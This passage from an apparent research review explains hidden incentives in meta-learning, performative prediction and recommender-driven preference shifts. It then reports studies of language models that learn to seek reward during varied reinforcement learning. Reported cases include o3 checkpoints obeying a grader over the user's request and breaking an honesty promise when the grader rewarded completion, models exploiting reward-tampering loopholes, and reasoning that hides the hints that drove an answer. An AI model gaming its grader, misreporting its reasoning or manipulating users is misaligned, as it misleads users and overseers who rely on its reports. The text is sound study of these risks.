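In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. When Q-learning agents swapped games, none cooperated in more than half of the rounds.

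On the simulated news site, however, context swapping made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site start with the same users but drift apart, so swapping may move a network to a copy where its predictions are no longer accurate. The method needs copies that stay similar and don't influence each other, but real groups of users may diverge and affect one another.

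### Learning and steering

A related field, performative prediction, studies how models affect the data they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began the field. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data produced by deploying a model with weights $\theta$. The model is performatively stable if retraining on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would give $\theta$ again. It is performatively optimal if no other weights $\theta'$ would have a lower loss on $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ than $\theta$ has on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$.

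In the prediction test with $\sigma^2 = 1$, predicting 0 for both numbers is stable and has an expected total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for $y_2$ lowers the total to about 1.25, but it isn't stable, because retraining on the resulting data would move the prediction back to 0. A learner passes the test if it stays at the stable model despite its higher error.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate the two ways to get a better score. If $\phi$ is the current model and $\theta$ its replacement, the new model's loss after deployment is

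$$\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

where $\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ is the average loss of $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$. In the example, switching to the higher prediction raises the learning term from 2 to 2.25, but the steering term is −1. An inner loop that trains on current data responds only to the learning term. An outer loop that compares models after deployment responds to the sum.

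The two fields therefore often have different aims. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe the optimal model as typically more desirable than a stable one because its loss is lower. Krueger and colleagues, by contrast, worry about learners that reach a lower loss by changing the data. But stability doesn't guarantee good effects either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it.

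Much of the theory concerns when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any online learner with sublinear regret, meaning that its average excess loss over the best fixed model shrinks to zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach a stable model with few deployments, which often cost far more than collecting data. These results fit the finding that ordinary learners usually don't steer the data.

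Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle when a model has a strong influence. Suppose a video's watch time is its quality $f^*$ plus $\beta$ times the predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and no penalty, predictions that start at zero grow to 1, 3 and 7 times the video's quality, and keep growing without limit. With a penalty of $\delta = 4$, they grow to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.31 times its quality and settle at a third. The scale is wrong, but the predictions still rank the videos by quality.

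Hardt's theorem assumes a fixed penalty $\delta$. In this example, raising $\delta$ from 4 to 9 reduces the final squared error from 1.78 times $(f^*)^2$ to 1.27 times $(f^*)^2$. A heavier penalty lowers the predictions, so the platform promotes videos less, people watch them less, and the error shrinks. An outer loop that chose $\delta$ by measuring accuracy after deployment would therefore keep raising the penalty and reducing watch time, even though each round of retraining only fits the latest data.

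### How far the results reach

Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally that an outer loop can change whether a learner acts on a hidden incentive, but they didn't show how often this happens in practice. They built the incentive into each environment, and the learners in the unit tests had only one or two numbers to adjust. The later theory of performative prediction covers the same feedback but doesn't include a comparison of learners with and without an outer loop.

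Each experiment also used a single task, whereas most of the meta-learners in earlier sections trained on many. If MAML trains on stored datasets, its predictions can't change them, so this incentive is absent. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first described the problem in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, and tied it to online training, in which a system keeps learning from data it has influenced. A company that tests several recommenders on separate groups of users and keeps the most successful one would create similar conditions, even if it didn't call the process meta-learning. Reward-seeking in language models is a separate question, because a model can learn what its grader rewards without changing the data.

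Such effects are difficult to check for in real recommenders. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all popular platforms kept their systems proprietary. Twitter had published parts of its algorithm but not the models' weights, which an audit for manipulation would most need.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating a recommender's effects on users' preferences before deployment. They point out that a recommender trained for long-term results has a direct incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy, with or without a separate outer loop. They use records of past behaviour to train a model of how preferences change, then use the model to predict the effects of a new recommender. Developers can penalise changes outside a range they consider safe, such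 as the changes that would happen without the recommender.

This approach works without the interchangeable groups of users that context swapping requires, but someone must decide which changes are acceptable. Its predictions also come from a model trained on the effects of older recommenders, so a new recommender that influences people in an unfamiliar way would be a distribution shift for that model.

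## Do language models trained on many tasks learn regularities of the training setup?

A learner can also exploit its training setup without changing any data. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning in many environments, such as coding projects and security exercises. These environments may have little in common except that an automatic grader, usually a program or another model, scores every attempt. A model that learns to infer what the grader rewards can do well in all of them. In deployment, there may be no grader, or the grader's scores may not match what the user wants.

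### How this training resembles meta-learning

Training a language model on many environments is close to memory-based meta-learning. Each environment corresponds to a task, and the mix of environments is the task distribution. In the inner loop, which runs within a single attempt, the model reads the instructions, tries something, sees an error message and adjusts, without changing its weights. The outer loop changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

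The comparison is loose, though. The meta-learners in earlier sections usually had correct answers for the new task in their context. A language model often gets its score only after an attempt ends, and it starts the next one with an empty context, so it has to predict from the instructions and files what will count as success. Its weights also hold a great deal of information from pretraining, including descriptions of how developers train and grade AI systems. A higher score may therefore come from new knowledge rather than a better way of learning. Since nobody can write down the distribution of environments, theorems about Bayes-optimal learners apply only by analogy.

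### Shortcuts inside the prompt

Language models have long followed accidental patterns in their prompts. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found something similar in newer models by adding hints to questions, for instance in the metadata. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

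Some newer examples involve the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the request and satisfied the grader. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

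Reinforcement learning can teach models such shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, including one that lets a model tamper with its reward and one in which the model evaluates itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* adds that these exploits behave like general skills, in that they can transfer to new tasks and help a model find more exploits.

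### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. A model can cheat out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker behaves well wherever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

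The rule "do what the grader rewards" is a regularity across tasks because the grader determines the reward in every training environment. It becomes a spurious correlation if the model relies on it in deployment and the grader is absent or mistaken.

A trait can spread during training simply because it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in one common form is

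$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Here $z$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait, $\bar z$ is its average, and $w$ is the factor by which a training step changes the response's probability. The transmission term covers changes in the trait score of a given response. Suppose half of a model's answers contain some habit, and 60% of those answers are right, compared with 40% of the others. If a training step multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.1 and of wrong ones by 0.9, the share of answers with the habit rises from 50% to 51%, even if the habit caused none of the right answers.

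To test the equation, the researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. They kept the trait scores fixed, which left only the selection term. Over 20 training steps, each feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction of the feature's change, but the size of the change varied between features.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis with trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

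An invented calculation shows how this could happen. In each environment, a model can use a trick that works only there, or it can reason about the grader, which works everywhere. The trick starts out 99 times as likely. Each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful approach by 1.1, but a trick gains only from rounds in its own environment. With 100 rounds in total, the result depends heavily on the number of environments:

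| Environments | Rounds in each | Final share of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 98% |

The starting probability matters too. If reasoning about the grader began at one in a million, its share with ten environments would still be only about 0.5%. *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model of the same question, finds that enough extra diversity can make up for a lower starting probability. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that diversity has this effect only if what the model learns in one environment transfers to others. Without transfer, the share in the calculation above would stay at 1% however many environments there were.

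The calculation also leaves out the strategy of trying to do what the user or developer intends. This strategy works across environments too, so variety also favours it. If graders always reward the intended behaviour, training gives neither strategy an advantage, and the starting model largely determines which is more common. Flawed graders give the advantage to reasoning about the grader. If that strategy gains a factor of 1.1 per round and following the intention gains 1.09, the odds shift towards the grader strategy by a factor of 2.5 over 100 rounds. The argument that variety favours general strategies over narrow ones is therefore fairly strong, but concluding that the winning strategy will be reward-seeking requires a further assumption about graders or starting odds.

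### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Following the grader and following the developer's intention look the same whenever the two agree. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about each. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

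$$\mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers it}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{users prefer it}), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

On the logit scale, a change of one percentage point counts for more when a habit is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as one from 95% to 98%.

The documents gave graders and users opposite preferences, which rules out the explanation that a model adopts the graders' preferred style to please users. A model that read only about graders might infer that users like the same style. The preferences covered three choices of coding style that make no difference to quality, such as single or double quotation marks. About 4,600 documents described each side's preferences, so each copy of the model read about 9,200. None of them described how AI models behave, so a model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

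To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

They then applied it to checkpoints from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

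Another test had higher stakes. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but had to break the promise to complete a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
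|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

### Other explanations for the results

The late o3 checkpoint might have absorbed the documents better. The small change in the comparisons without a grader counts against this, but longer training could still have made it easier for the model to recall and use information about graders specifically. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the percentages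 are a poor guide to how often an unmodified model would lie.

The experiment also doesn't test the prediction about variety, because later checkpoints had trained for longer and the comparison doesn't separate the amount of training from the range of environments. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few kinds of environment and others on many, with graders of equal quality, and then measure reward-seeking in each copy.

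It is also unclear how far reward-seeking extends beyond graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily on benchmarks but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be led to do things it otherwise refused if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

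Yudelson and Ivanov report a compatible result. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied coding environments that allowed cheating, and the cheating carried over to environments with a different structure. Both results are consistent with a model having learned two families of tasks, graded and ungraded, and using the context to identify which one applies, much as the small transformers described earlier selected between families of functions.

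According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that quick habits, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to get a high score do not. This suspicion is based largely on everyday experience with two models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between automatic graders, which a model can hack, and looser graders, which it can only flatter. If models treat people as the second kind, their misbehaviour towards users will be subtler.

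If models seek reward only on tasks that look graded, much ordinary use would be safer than tests suggest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* provides some evidence for this, reporting that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But real work can also look graded, since a company may run automatic tests on an agent's code or show the agent a performance score, as training environments do.

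### Why adding more tasks may not help

Varied tasks help when they break a misleading regularity, as when the scanner's mark means different things at different hospitals. A developer can't break the link between the grader and the reward by adding environments, because the grader sets the reward in every one. Similarly, adding training hospitals can't reveal the problem with the marks if every hospital follows the same pattern.

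The usual remedy for a misleading cue is to add training cases in which following the cue leads to unintended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking. If the new grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model that anticipates this also behaves as intended, so training does not penalise it. If the grader mistakenly rewards some other behaviour, training rewards the model for producing that behaviour.

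Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models in traits such as truthfulness and fairness, using realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. Performance improved on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. This is evidence that varied training can make desirable traits generalise too, but benchmarks are graded, so a reward-seeking model could also improve by correctly predicting what earns a high score. Testing these models with documents in which the grader rewards behaviour the developer doesn't want would help to distinguish the two explanations.

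Developers can also change the other conditions that favour reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research, a model's final patterns of behaviour depend on both selection in training and how likely each pattern was beforehand. This suggests working on the starting model as well as the environments. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's properties before heavy reinforcement learning affect what the training reinforces. Repairing or removing environments that reward cheating would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking over honest effort. Adding more environments of the same quality would not reduce it and, by the argument above, could help reward-seeking displace narrower habits.

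### Using meta-learning to keep the grader accurate

Meta-learning can also improve the grader. When no program can check an answer, developers often grade it with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. As the language model trains, its responses change, and the reward model must score text unlike its training examples. It may then give nearly the same score to responses of quite different quality.

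Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. Their method, MetaRM, samples several new responses to each prompt from the current language model. An inner step changes the reward model's weights $\theta$ to spread out the scores of these responses, and the outer loop then reduces the error of the changed model on the original human choices:

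$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

Here $J$ measures how far apart the new scores are, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the human choices. The new responses need no human labels.

The researchers considered two kinds of shift: the gradual change in the language model's responses during training, and a move to data outside the reward model's original distribution. In both cases, the adapted reward model produced better language models than an unadapted one, and the gains continued over repeated rounds of training.

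However, spreading out the scores gives the reward model no new information about which response is better, since that information still comes from the old human choices. If people in the original data preferred longer answers because they happened to be more complete, and the language model has since learned to pad its answers, MetaRM could widen the score gap in favour of padded answers. Correcting that would require new human judgements of the padded answers.
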